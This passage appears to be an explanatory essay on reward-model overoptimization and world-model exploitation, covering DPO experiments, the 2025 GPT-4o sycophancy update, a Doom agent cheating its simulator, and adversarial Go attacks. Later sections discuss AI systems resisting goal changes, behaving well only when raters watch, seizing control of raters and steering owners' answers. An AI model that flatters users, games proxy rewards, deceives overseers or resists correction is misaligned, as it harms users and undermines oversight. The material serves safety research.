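Some developers skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, a method called direct preference optimization (DPO). Training raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measured against the model's starting probabilities. Overoptimization may still happen, even though there is no separate reward model to exploit.

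*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found overoptimization in DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. The researchers used these methods to train models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, with seven settings that let the models move different distances from their starting points. GPT-4 then judged how often each model's summaries were better than ones written by people.

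As the allowed distance grew, the win rate rose and then fell. Models allowed to move far often did best after a quarter of a pass through the training data. The reinforcement learning curve from 2022 fitted these results well when GPT-4's win rates replaced the gold reward. Model size also mattered. The 1-billion-parameter models started to get worse almost at once, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model trained with IPO showed little or no decline.

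Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. A prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons. One person preferred the first answer to the second, and another preferred the second to the first. DPO minimizes its training penalty by treating those two answers equally. The penalty is the same whether it gives each a probability of 50% or gives both a probability of zero and puts everything on the third answer, which nobody judged. Real data leave far more room for this because they cover a tiny fraction of possible answers.

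A DPO-trained model also contains an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much training changed its probability. Among models of the same size, how accurately these scores picked the preferred answer had no discernible relationship with the quality of the models' summaries. The usual accuracy test was therefore of little use for predicting overoptimization here too.

### When quality levels off instead of falling

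A rise followed by a fall is common but not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) lists other patterns that are theoretically possible when a system picks among sampled answers, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery.

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, trained two proxy reward models, one from the Qwen family and one from the Llama family, and matched them so that both were right on about 79.8% of held-out comparisons. They then used reinforcement learning to optimize small language models from both families against each proxy. The gold reward, an average of two larger reward models, rose and then plateaued while the proxy scores kept climbing. By the end, 41% to 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in gold reward, but the gold reward never fell more than 0.1 standard deviations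 below its peak.

The researchers credit the plateau to their KL penalty. This fits with the 2022 experiments, in which a KL penalty had much the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early.

The average hid large changes in behaviour. Wang and colleagues asked about 300 things that don't exist, such as invented laws, novels and towns. Before reinforcement learning, the two language models made up details 83% and 95% of the time. After optimization against the Qwen proxy, they did so 97% to 100% of the time. Those optimized against the Llama proxy did so only 17% and 30% of the time, but they also left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, usually explaining how to look the answer up. In the worst case, the share of correct answers fell from 35% to 2%.

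The two proxies were equally accurate on ordinary comparisons, but they made errors in different places, and optimizing against them led to opposite kinds of bad behaviour. A developer couldn't have predicted which kind from a single accuracy figure.

In other recent experiments, quality clearly fell. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to satisfy checklists for medical and scientific answers. A weaker language model, gpt-4o-mini, marked the answers during training, and a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.6, provided the gold score on separate test questions. On the medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score kept rising to 72%. On the science questions, the gold score fell from about 67% to 46%. A judge that was too generous by a constant amount could not have produced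 the medical result, because its score would have risen and fallen with the gold score.

Developers can also retrain the reward model during training, but the benefit may be short-lived. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update restored a proxy reward model's agreement with a stronger expert model. When the proxy had learned only from the expert's numerical scores, overoptimization returned within 200 training steps every time. A proxy that had also learned from the expert's written comments resisted overoptimization better.

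### Legal answers that never reach a conclusion

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) used a much cruder proxy. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded it only for citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. They wrote this scoring rule by hand, so the experiment shows what can happen with a bad proxy but doesn't measure how accurate learned reward models are.

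During training, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. On 320 test questions, accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%. The true reward could stay near zero while accuracy fell because a correct answer earned 1, a wrong one −1, and no answer 0. Before training, the model gave roughly as many right answers as wrong ones, so their rewards nearly cancelled out. After training, it gave a properly formatted answer only 10.9% of the time, down from 90%, so most responses earned zero. Average true reward on the test questions therefore fell only from about 0.10 to about 0.03.

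The model may have run out of space to answer rather than learned to avoid answering. It was instructed to put its conclusion last, and the researchers cut off every response at 256 tokens, the word fragments that language models write in. Responses grew until they reached that limit. When the trained model did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, but it answered only about 35 times, too few to show that its legal reasoning had survived. The experiment was also a single training run. It still shows how a proxy that rewards length can damage answers in a way its designers didn't foresee, and how a true reward that stays flat can conceal the damage.

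### What a gold model leaves out

A gold model makes these experiments affordable, but it is only another learned scorer. In the riddle experiment, the proxy's highest-scoring answer out of 30,000 was about a pothole that lets water in and damages passing vehicles. The gold model gave this answer 0.55, more than it had given "A sponge". Most people would think "A sponge" is the better answer, but the pothole counts as an improvement in the experiment.

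The experiment by Gao and colleagues measures the gap between a proxy and the labels used to train it. Optimization can also exploit a second gap, between the labels and what people actually want. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand trained with human feedback that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it, because the people judging it couldn't tell the difference. A gold model can't reveal such a mistake, because the gold model's judgments are correct by definition in the experiment.

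A gold model is also more consistent than a group of people, who disagree, get tired and change their minds. Gold and proxy models may share blind spots if developers build them in similar ways, which would make a proxy look safer than it is. In the 2020 summary experiment, people judged the optimized summaries directly, so the rise and fall isn't just an artefact of using one model to test another. The exact curves measured with a gold model might still be different with human judges.

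### A flattering update to ChatGPT

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trains its models with several reward signals. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse. OpenAI had said earlier, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

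Before release, the model did well on standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but no test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model because users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

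This case shows the second gap, which a gold model can't measure. The clicks were real human judgments, but a reward model that predicted them perfectly could still have favoured flattery over answers that served users better in the long run. Overoptimization wasn't measured here as it was in the gold-model experiments. OpenAI published no curve of quality against training, and it changed several things at once, including how the model used new data and its memory of past conversations. Its explanation is also an early assessment of its own product.

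## Does approximate world knowledge fail too when a planner optimizes against it?

Suppose the household robot now scores outcomes perfectly, but its world model wrongly predicts that plates put out with the rubbish will be back in the cupboard, clean, the next morning. When the owner asks for a clean kitchen, the robot searches for the plan with the best predicted result. The model predicts that throwing out the plates is a quick way to get them clean, so the robot throws them out, just as it did when the reward model was at fault.

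Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that look good only because its world model is wrong. If this is as common and as serious as the overoptimization of reward models, it is misleading to say that a planner can tolerate errors about facts but not about values. The harm from errors would depend on whether a search is optimizing against the model, whatever the model is about.

### An agent that cheated in its own simulator

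In a well-known example, *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained an agent to survive in a scene from the video game Doom. Monsters across the room shoot fireballs, and the agent earns a point for every time step it stays alive, up to 2,100 steps (about a minute). An average score above 750 counts as solving the task.

The researchers recorded 10,000 games of random play. One neural network learned to compress each frame into 64 numbers, and another learned to predict the next compressed frame and whether the agent would die. Together they formed a rough simulator of the game. An evolutionary algorithm then trained a small controller entirely inside it, favouring versions that survived longer.

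In early experiments, the controller found a way of moving that, in some games, stopped the simulated monsters from shooting. If a fireball started to form, the agent could move in a way that put it out. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explain that such a strategy usually leads the agent into situations unlike the training data, where the simulator's predictions are wrong. The controller also had access to the simulator's internal memory, which made these tricks easier to find.

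Adding randomness to the simulator's predictions made its flaws harder to exploit. The researchers trained controllers at five levels of randomness and tested each in the real game.

| Randomness setting | Average score in the simulator | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

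Random play scores 210 in the real game. At the two lowest settings, the controller was nearly perfect in the simulator but slightly worse than random play in the real game. At 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the agent did, so the simulator was wrong about the main danger and the result isn't purely a case of exploitation.

At a temperature of 1.15, the controller beat the best score on the public leaderboard, 820, even though the simulator couldn't accurately track the number of monsters in the room. The agent could learn to dodge fireballs from approximate knowledge, provided that it couldn't rely on the simulator's mistakes.

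### Searching for too long

Other planners search when they act, so researchers can watch exploitation develop during a single decision. Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026) did this in *CriticJEPA* with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. The planner began with random sequences of actions and repeatedly adjusted them to reduce the predicted distance from a goal. At 720 points in the maze, the researchers carried out the chosen actions and compared the actual outcome with the prediction.

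The first 10 adjustments reduced the real distance from 25.3 to 23.0, in the world model's internal units. It was 22.8 after 30 adjustments and 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between prediction and reality nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7. This resembles the results for the language models whose gold reward levelled off while the proxy's score kept climbing.

The world model was also no better than chance at picking the best of the plans that long searches produced. Given eight action sequences from earlier recordings, it picked the best one 27% of the time, against 12.5% for a random choice. Given eight plans from long searches, the same model picked the best one only 12% of the time. It was useful for comparing plans only when a search had not already tuned them to score well on it.

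A smaller study offers weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *When More Planning Hurts*, Chen (2026) varied how many adjustments a planner made to one decision in a block-pushing task. With 4, 8 and 12 adjustments, the planner succeeded in 9, 8 and 7 of 16 trials. The two additional failures came from the same starting scene, one of eight. In that scene, extra planning cut the predicted cost from 19.7 to 10.3 with one world model and from 21.7 to 7.5 with another, but the task failed both times. Chen acknowledges that later decisions or a poor measure of distance, rather than false predictions, may have caused the failures.

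### Nearly every imperfect model gets some ranking backwards

Experiments can show that exploitation happens, but not whether a better model would prevent it. A 2026 theorem, adapted from earlier work on rewards, partly answers that question.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy hackable if it ranks any two policies in the opposite order from the true reward, where a policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values each room equally. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both of the other rooms. If the proxy counts the bedroom as well, it is no longer hackable, because it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one.

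*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) keeps the reward fixed and lets the predictions vary instead. Write J_real for the total reward a policy would earn on average in reality, and J_model for the total that the world model predicts. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, A and B, such that

J_real(A) > J_real(B), but J_model(B) > J_model(A)

A planner that relies on the model will choose B over A, and do worse.

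The paper proves that nearly every imperfect world model is exploitable in this sense, with two exceptions. A model is safe if it ranks all the policies exactly as they rank in reality, even if its predictions are otherwise inaccurate. The definition also can't apply if the policies all earn the same in reality, or all earn the same according to the model. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and a set of policies with room to adjust the probability of each action slightly in any direction.

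The proof compares two directions at each policy: the adjustment that increases the real reward fastest and the one that increases the predicted reward fastest. If these directions differ anywhere, some small adjustment raises one reward and lowers the other, so the model ranks the policies before and after it in the wrong order. If the directions are the same everywhere, the paper shows that the model must rank every pair of policies correctly.

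The theorem still applies if the planner considers only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that almost always take the same action in a given situation. The same proof yields the main result of Skalse and colleagues, that on large sets of policies, any proxy that ranks policies differently from the true reward is hackable, unless the proxy or the true reward treats all policies as equal. A nearly right model of either facts or values will therefore almost always rank some pair of options the wrong way round.

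That is less alarming than it sounds, because the two policies might differ by a millionth of a point, and a planner might never compare them. Skalse and colleagues similarly describe their own definition as arguably too strict. A dishwashing robot could in principle solve climate change, which would be very valuable but earn no dishwashing reward. That technically makes the reward hackable, but the robot is very unlikely to come across this behaviour while learning to wash dishes. They also noted in 2022 that developers who took some care had usually avoided reward hacking in practice.

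The two theories differ when a planner chooses from a finite list of policies. Skalse and colleagues proved that there is then always some imperfect proxy that is useful and unhackable, a result that needed a small correction in 2026. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* shows that world models have no matching guarantee. Its counterexample has three policies, and the guarantee fails there only because every possible world model ranks them correctly. The counterexample therefore doesn't show that false predictions are more dangerous than false scores.

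### A wrong score can do more than a wrong prediction

Whenever a false world model reverses the ranking of two policies, some false reward would reverse the same ranking for an agent with perfect predictions. But a false reward can also reverse some rankings that no false world model would reverse for an agent with the correct reward.

We can easily construct the false reward by comparing what the agent would really do under the good policy and the bad one, then rewarding whatever happens more often under the bad one. The robot that expects its plates to come back prefers to throw them out. A second robot, which knows they won't come back, will have the same preference if its reward model rewards carrying plates to the bin.

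A machine with two buttons shows why this doesn't work the other way round. The true reward is one point for every press of the left button. A faulty reward that gives the point for pressing the right button instead makes the worst policy look like the best. No false belief about consequences could do this, because the points depend only on which button the agent presses, not on what happens afterwards.

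So an objective can go wrong in every way that a world model can, and in other ways too. This gives limited support to the idea that values are more delicate than world models. The support is limited because the construction deals with only one pair of policies at a time, and we can't use it to determine which errors are larger or more common. In most practical tasks the consequences do matter, and a planner can fail through either kind of error.

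### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

Some reversals are trivial, so the 2026 paper also covers when a planner can avoid the serious ones. It counts a reversal as serious only if the real gap and the predicted gap between the two policies both exceed a tolerance ε. Whether a planner can avoid these reversals depends on how far ahead it looks and how accurate its predictions are.

Planners usually give less weight to later rewards, multiplying the weight by a factor γ (gamma) at each step. Adding up all the weights gives 1/(1 − γ), the effective horizon. If γ is 0.9, for example, the planner behaves roughly as if it cared about the next 10 steps. The model's error, δ (delta), is the largest amount by which it can misjudge the probability of anything that might happen at the next step, in any situation and after any action. If each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, no serious reversal is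 possible as long as the effective horizon is no longer than

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Suppose the model's probabilities are never off by more than 0.01 and the designer will tolerate reversals of up to one point. The square root is then √(0 + 4/0.01) = 20, and the safe horizon is (2 + 20)/2 = 11 steps. With the same tolerance, the error must be no more than 0.0025 to plan 21 steps ahead, and no more than 0.0001 to plan 101 steps ahead. Doubling the horizon means cutting the error to roughly a quarter.

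The formula comes from the simulation lemma, a result that Kearns and Singh published in 2002 and that Lobel and Parr later sharpened. It limits how far a policy's predicted total reward can be from the total it would really earn. If h is the effective horizon, then

largest error in the total = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

When δ is small, this is about δ × h², until the error approaches the whole reward. By contrast, if the reward is wrong by at most 0.01 at each step, the total is wrong by at most 0.01 × h.

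| Effective horizon | Largest error if each reward is off by 0.01 | Largest error if each prediction is off by 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 11 | 0.11 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 909 |

A wrong reward affects the total once each time it occurs, but a wrong prediction can leave the agent somewhere it didn't plan to be, which may change every later reward.

In the worst case, small errors in a world model can lead a planner to a much worse choice. For example, a robot might have two cleaning tools, one harmless and the other with a 1% chance at each step of breaking the robot for good. The world model swaps their risks, so none of its probabilities is off by more than 0.01. With an effective horizon of 100 steps, the harmless tool is really worth 100 points and the dangerous one about 50, but the robot will choose the dangerous one.

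Over a long plan, then, small errors about facts can do much more harm than small errors in scoring. This counts strongly against the simple claim that approximate facts are safe and approximate values aren't. But the table compares worst cases. In the two exploitable pairs of models that the paper presents from its search with a 10-step horizon, the largest reversals were 0.66 and 4.35 points, while the formula allows up to 8.79 and 8.52.

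The table also assumes that the errors are small everywhere. Because δ is a uniform error, the theorem doesn't cover a world model that is right on average but badly wrong about one situation the planner can reach. The same is true of the reward column. The error on the bare kitchen was much larger than 0.01, and a reward error that large can ruin a plan of any length. Both kinds of model need a low uniform error when the search is strong, but the original claim applied that standard only to values.

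### Factual models outside planning

Other systems besides planners can search for a factual model's mistakes. An image classifier, for example, is a factual model of what is in a picture. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2015) started with arbitrary images and repeatedly altered them, keeping changes that made a classifier more confident in some label. This produced static and abstract patterns that no person would recognize as anything. The classifiers did well on ordinary photographs, but they labelled these patterns as particular animals and objects with over 99% confidence.

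Developers have reduced this weakness but not removed it. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson et al., 2024) reports that the best classifiers label almost 100% of the images in a standard collection correctly. When an attacker can change every pixel slightly, the best accuracy falls to about 74%. The researchers estimate that people would get about 90% right under the same kind of attack, because some of the altered images no longer clearly show the original object.

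Go programs have a similar problem even though they are given the exact rules. KataGo, one of the strongest, combines the rules with a neural network that estimates who is winning, and it plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a program trained specifically to beat it. This adversary steers the game until KataGo's stones form a loop, then captures them. The attack worked even when KataGo examined up to ten million positions before each move. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned to carry out the attack without a computer and convincingly beat several superhuman programs.

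KataGo's developer responded by adding positions from such attacks to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that new versions of the attack still worked, though less often than the original had against an undefended KataGo. One won 65% of its games against the December 2023 KataGo when it examined 4,096 positions per move, and another won 56% against the May 2024 KataGo at 65,536. People find these positions easy to handle.

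These games show how far uniform error can exceed average error. KataGo's judgments are excellent in the positions that ordinary opponents create, which is enough for most players. But an opponent who searches for positions that KataGo misjudges can beat it repeatedly with one of them.

Biologists face the same problem when they use a neural network to design proteins. The network learns from laboratory measurements to predict how well a protein will work, and a search then finds the sequence with the best prediction. Freschlin and colleagues (2024), in *Neural network extrapolation to distant regions of the protein fitness landscape*, built and tested thousands of designs for a protein that binds to antibodies. With simple networks, the search found good proteins fairly close to the ones in the data. More sophisticated networks led it much further away, to proteins that still folded properly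 but no longer bound to antibodies. Averaging the predictions of several such networks made the designs more reliable close to the data.

Learned predictors are still useful in this field. Bryant and colleagues (2021) used them to redesign part of the shell of a virus that carries genes into cells (*Deep diversification of an AAV capsid protein by machine learning*). Of the 201,426 variants they made, 110,689 formed working shells, and many of these had a dozen or more changes. Because biologists can make and test large batches of designs, a method can be valuable even if many of its predictions are wrong.

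### Why planning often works anyway

Planning with learned models often works very well, even though errors about facts can do so much harm. The standard example is MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind that Schrittwieser and colleagues described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). MuZero planned with a model it had learned from play, without access to the rules during its search. At Go, chess and shogi, it still matched AlphaZero, an earlier superhuman program that had the rules.

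More search improved MuZero's play. In Go, it kept improving even with about a hundred times as much search time as it had during training. In Atari games, the benefit was smaller and levelled off at around 100 simulated continuations per move, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. MuZero had trained by playing the real games, so plans that relied on false predictions tended to lose.

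More recent evidence comes from robot control, where *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) tested a planner on 24 simulated tasks, such as making a humanoid run and putting an object on a shelf. The planner starts with five three-step action sequences from a policy that is already fairly good and adjusts each sequence once. It uses the world model 15 times per decision, compared with 9,216 times for the planner it replaced. On average, it scored 20.5% higher than the better of the two existing systems it was built on.

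Spieler and Behnke also looked for model exploitation directly. On a task of swinging up a two-jointed pendulum, they found only small differences between the rewards the model predicted and those the agent received. They think this is probably because the planner didn't look very far ahead, and that replanning at every step may have helped. They measured the differences on only this task and didn't test the two explanations separately. In other trials, looking further ahead or making more adjustments sometimes lowered performance, which fits the first explanation.

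A light search can therefore be an advantage, and other recent planners use one too. The planner in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) has learned from experience how to improve a plan. In three domains, it matched or beat the strongest existing planners with 9 simulated runs per decision, while the strongest competing method needed 9,000.

In the maze experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the long search with a generator that had learned from recorded movements which actions tend to lead where, and used the world model only to choose among its suggestions. Across three separately trained world models, success rose from 67.6% to 78.7%. Making five small adjustments to each suggestion, with a penalty for moving far from the original, raised it to 89.1% with about a twenty-sixth of the original computation. In a test with one of the models, success fell from 94.7% with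 two adjustments to 90.7% with twenty. The researchers improved success without correcting the world model's errors, by limiting the search that led the planner to them.

Staying close to familiar actions makes exploitation less common but doesn't eliminate it, according to *Back on Track* (2026). The paper describes a planner that steps in when a robot is failing at a task and looks for corrections similar to what the robot would normally do. The planner carries out only the first few actions of its best plan, then hands control back. If the robot still hasn't recovered, the planner starts again from where the robot is now.

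Replanning works because it replaces a prediction with an observation. Suppose a robot plans ten steps, and each prediction adds a small error about where it will be. If it carries out all ten without looking, the errors accumulate. When it looks around and replans after each step, every new plan starts from its real position, so earlier errors don't carry over. Replanning doesn't make the world model more accurate, because that takes new data.

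A robot that looks only three steps ahead can't predict most of what its actions will lead to, so planners like Dream-MPC add a learned estimate of the reward that will follow the last step. This estimate can also be wrong, and the planner will favour actions for which it is too high. On a harder task, making a simulated dog run, Spieler and Behnke found that one of the existing systems overestimated future reward early in training and underestimated it later. With the other, the runs with the largest errors in these estimates tended to get the least reward.

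Replanning also helps only if the robot can recover from its first few steps. A robot that wrongly expects a door to be open will find it closed and choose another route. If it throws plates away because it wrongly expects to get them back, it may not discover the mistake until the lorry has taken them.

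## Why might errors about facts get corrected when errors about values do not?

The robot that expected its plates to come back will eventually open an empty cupboard. Its makers can then use the difference between what it predicted and what it saw to retrain its world model. The robot whose reward model gave the bare kitchen the highest score will also open an empty cupboard, but it will have predicted this correctly. Nothing it sees in the kitchen shows that the score is wrong, so the reward model will keep rating bare kitchens highly.

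*AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), an essay on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that when a system has a false belief, "reality hits back" at its predictions, and training can then correct whatever produced them. Questions about what the world is like have roughly one right answer, so these corrections all move the system towards the same beliefs. Training does not correct a wrong goal in this way if the goal led to good behaviour in every training case. Many different goals can produce the same behaviour in those cases, and a system could pursue any of them consistently while having accurate beliefs.

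Yudkowsky's main example is human evolution. Natural selection favoured people who left many descendants, and produced a species that can fly to the Moon but also uses contraception. Engineers with false beliefs about rocket fuel will see their rocket fail, but a couple who use contraception get what they wanted, even though they do badly by the standard that shaped their ancestors.

The difference between errors about facts and errors about values appears when a system reaches a new situation. A wrong prediction produces a mismatch with what happens, which the system can record by itself. A wrong score produces no such mismatch, so a person has to notice that the result is bad and tell the system. Goals do get feedback during training. If a reward model scored dirty kitchens above clean ones, its scores would conflict with the raters' choices, and training would soon fix it. A false belief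 also goes uncorrected if it concerns a situation that never arises.

### What an agent gains from being corrected

A second argument is that an agent has an incentive to correct its factual errors. Suppose a robot correctly gives 8 points to a tidy kitchen with plates and 0 to a kitchen without them, but thinks that throwing the plates out will earn 10 because they will come back clean. It throws them out and gets 0. If it had known the truth, it would have washed the plates and earned 8, so the correct belief is worth 8 points by the robot's own scoring.

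Another robot has accurate beliefs but wrongly gives the bare kitchen 10 points. It throws out the plates and gets all 10. If its owner corrected the scoring, the robot would wash the plates in future, which earns only 8 points under its current scoring. By that scoring, the correction would make the result 2 points worse.

*The Basic AI Drives* (2007), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, argues that almost all sufficiently advanced AI systems would protect their goals from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a transcript of his presentation of the paper, he imagines an agent that loves books until an arsonist gives it the goal of burning them. The agent would then work against everything it had wanted, so it has a reason to prevent the change beforehand. By contrast, a rational agent updates its beliefs whenever it gets new evidence.

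Omohundro expects agents to keep the goals they have, with three exceptions. An agent might have an odd goal that refers to its own stored goals, delete parts of its goals to save memory, or adopt a desire for revenge to deter its rivals.

The argument assumes an agent that foresees the effects of changing its goals and chooses accordingly. To support this, Omohundro uses a theorem from economics that agents with inconsistent preferences can be exploited. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could drive in circles forever. *AI prediction case study 5* replies that the theorem doesn't directly imply that an AI will be driven to become consistent. If a household robot only scores ways of washing up, errors in its scores would last until somebody noticed them. But the robot would never consider resisting a software update to fix them, because resisting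 isn't one of its options.

### Learning from a missed grasp

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* reports finding and correcting a factual error of this kind. A simulated robot arm had to pick up a cube and move it. The planner had trained only on a world model's predictions, and one of the two world models tested, LeWM, predicted that the cube would attach to the arm even when the grasp missed. The planner exploited this error, which better planning could not have fixed.

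The researchers therefore let the planner act in the simulated environment and recorded what happened. Each round of correction used 3,600 attempts, including failures. They mixed these with an equal share of the original expert recordings, trained the world model a little further on the mixture, and then retrained the planner. They ran two rounds with each world model and kept the result of whichever round did better in separate validation trials.

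| World model | Success before | Success after | Rescaled score before | Rescaled score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWM | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4 | 88.6 |
| PLDM | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6 | 84.8 |

An arm that did nothing counted as successful 56% of the time, so the researchers also reported the results on a scale where doing nothing scores 0 and perfect performance scores 100. The rise from 66.6 to 84.8 with PLDM is therefore the same improvement, from the same trials, as the rise from 85.3% to 93.3%.

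Missed grasps that the model predicted as successes became much rarer with LeWM. The correction was incomplete, and a second round with LeWM brought no further gain in validation. The researchers reported corrected results only for the nearer of two goal distances, and they don't know when exploitation will return. But the world model could learn directly from recordings that showed where the cube was, so nobody had to judge whether a grasp was good.

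### Asking people what is realistic

Recording real failures can be expensive or dangerous. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) proposes repairing world models with human judgments instead. A person would see two short sequences generated by the model and choose the more physically realistic one. Even people who can't control a robot well can easily see that an object has passed through a wall.

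The training uses the same Bradley–Terry formula as a reward model, but each sequence's score is the log probability that the world model assigns to its events. Training on people's choices therefore raises the probability that the world model assigns to realistic events. The method also asks mostly about situations where several copies of the world model disagree, because a planner is most likely to find errors there.

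The wording of the question matters a great deal. Suppose one imagined robot reaches the exit of a maze in three steps by going through a wall, and another takes seven steps along the corridors. If people are asked which robot did better, they might choose the first, and a reward model trained on that answer would reinforce the exploit of going through the wall. They would choose the second if asked which was more realistic.

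With 1,600 comparisons, the method raised the accuracy of world models for four sizes of maze from 84–88% to 94–97%. Choosing questions without regard to disagreement raised it only to 90–93%. But each comparison provides little information. When Bhamidipaty and colleagues trained world models from scratch without targeting questions, they needed about a million comparisons to match what a model learned from 1,000 recorded events. The answers came from a program that knew the true rules, so the experiments don't show how well the method would work with real people.

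In *RENEW*, people's judgments could correct both beliefs and values, which weakens any simple contrast in which reality corrects beliefs and people correct values. The two still differ when those judgments are wrong. A robot will eventually bump into a wall that a person mistakenly accepted it could pass through, but no collision will reveal the mistake when a person wrongly prefers the photograph of the bare kitchen.

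### Why human ratings are a weaker check

With both the arm that missed the cube and the robot hand that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball, a learned model treated a failed grasp as a success. New recordings corrected the arm's world model because they showed the cube left behind. But the hand was learning from people who couldn't see that it had missed, so more of their judgments would have reinforced the error.

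More ratings help when the errors are random. If each rater picks the worse of two kitchens 20% of the time, independently of the others, the majority of 11 raters will be right almost 99% of the time. But if the photographs never show the inside of the cupboard, all the raters can make the same mistake, however many there are.

Yudkowsky argues that human raters make systematic errors, and that the best predictor of their ratings will therefore predict those errors too. A reward model that reproduces the raters' mistakes will score better on the usual accuracy test than one that doesn't.

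In *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings*, a published dialogue with John Wentworth, Eli Tyre questioned whether biased ratings were so dangerous. Tyre suggested that a reward model that was slightly off in a predictable direction might lose some value in some places, but that this would not be a catastrophe. Wentworth agreed that an error would be fine if it was small everywhere, as in the 2ε bound. But he thought the word "bias" was misleading because it suggests ratings that are nearly right. He argued that in many situations, people's ratings are very far from what they want.

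Wentworth began with everyday examples. Queues might take up 95% of a day at a theme park but only 30% of someone's memory of it, so a rating given afterwards would overstate how pleasant the day was. People also misjudge how much a long commute will affect them. He thinks mild optimization for such ratings would produce a world that looks comfortable but often leaves people dissatisfied.

Stronger optimization raises a different worry. Wentworth expects a capable AI to learn both a concept of human happiness much like ours and how the rating process works. Whenever happiness and high ratings conflict during training, pursuing high ratings earns more reward, so training favours an AI that aims for them. Once deployed, such an AI might force the raters to press the approval button, or fill the database with approvals, even though it understood what people had meant by their ratings.

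Tyre replied that raters would strongly penalize any attempt to seize control of them, and that an AI might learn a simple aversion to harming people long before it understood the rating process. Wentworth answered that training can only include such an attempt in a simulation. An AI that knew this might refrain because the real raters were watching, then reason differently when it had a chance to control the real raters.

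Much depends on how far the AI generalizes. Tyre wanted it to go from separate lessons about knives and guns to a general rule against violating people's bodies. If it went further and treated every lesson as evidence about what earns a good rating, the rule's protection would disappear. The dialogue has no experiment showing where a real system would stop. The update that made ChatGPT flatter users was probably a milder case of this problem. *When Your AIs Deceive You* also gives a proof that deception is one way training on human feedback can fail.

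### Correcting the objective later

Feedback about values does exist, but it has to come through people. Developers can change an objective after they see what it does. OpenAI, for example, reversed its flattering update within days. In the kitchen example, the owner could photograph the bare shelves, mark the picture as terrible and retrain the reward model.

Correction is harder if the system can influence what people tell it. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* considers an agent whose reward depends on a person's answer to a question. Suppose a robot asks its owner whether clear surfaces matter more than anything else in the kitchen. If the owner says yes, the robot can earn 10 points by throwing everything out, but if the owner says no, it can earn at most 8. A robot that maximizes its eventual reward has a reason to get a yes, perhaps by asking just after the owner has tripped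 over a pile of dishes. The article recommends learning processes that the agent can't steer through its choice of actions.

People can also make later corrections only if the first failure leaves them able to. Yudkowsky argues that developers can learn a great deal from weaker systems, but that a sufficiently powerful one might do irreversible harm the first time its objective goes wrong. In his view, most of the danger comes from having to succeed on that first attempt. The reply works well for a system like the kitchen robot, because its owner can buy more plates.

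### Agents that are unsure of their objective

Researchers have also tried to design agents that welcome correction. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) restates a 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, who called an agent corrigible if it tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, and tends to repair safety measures that break. At best, they could make an agent indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off.

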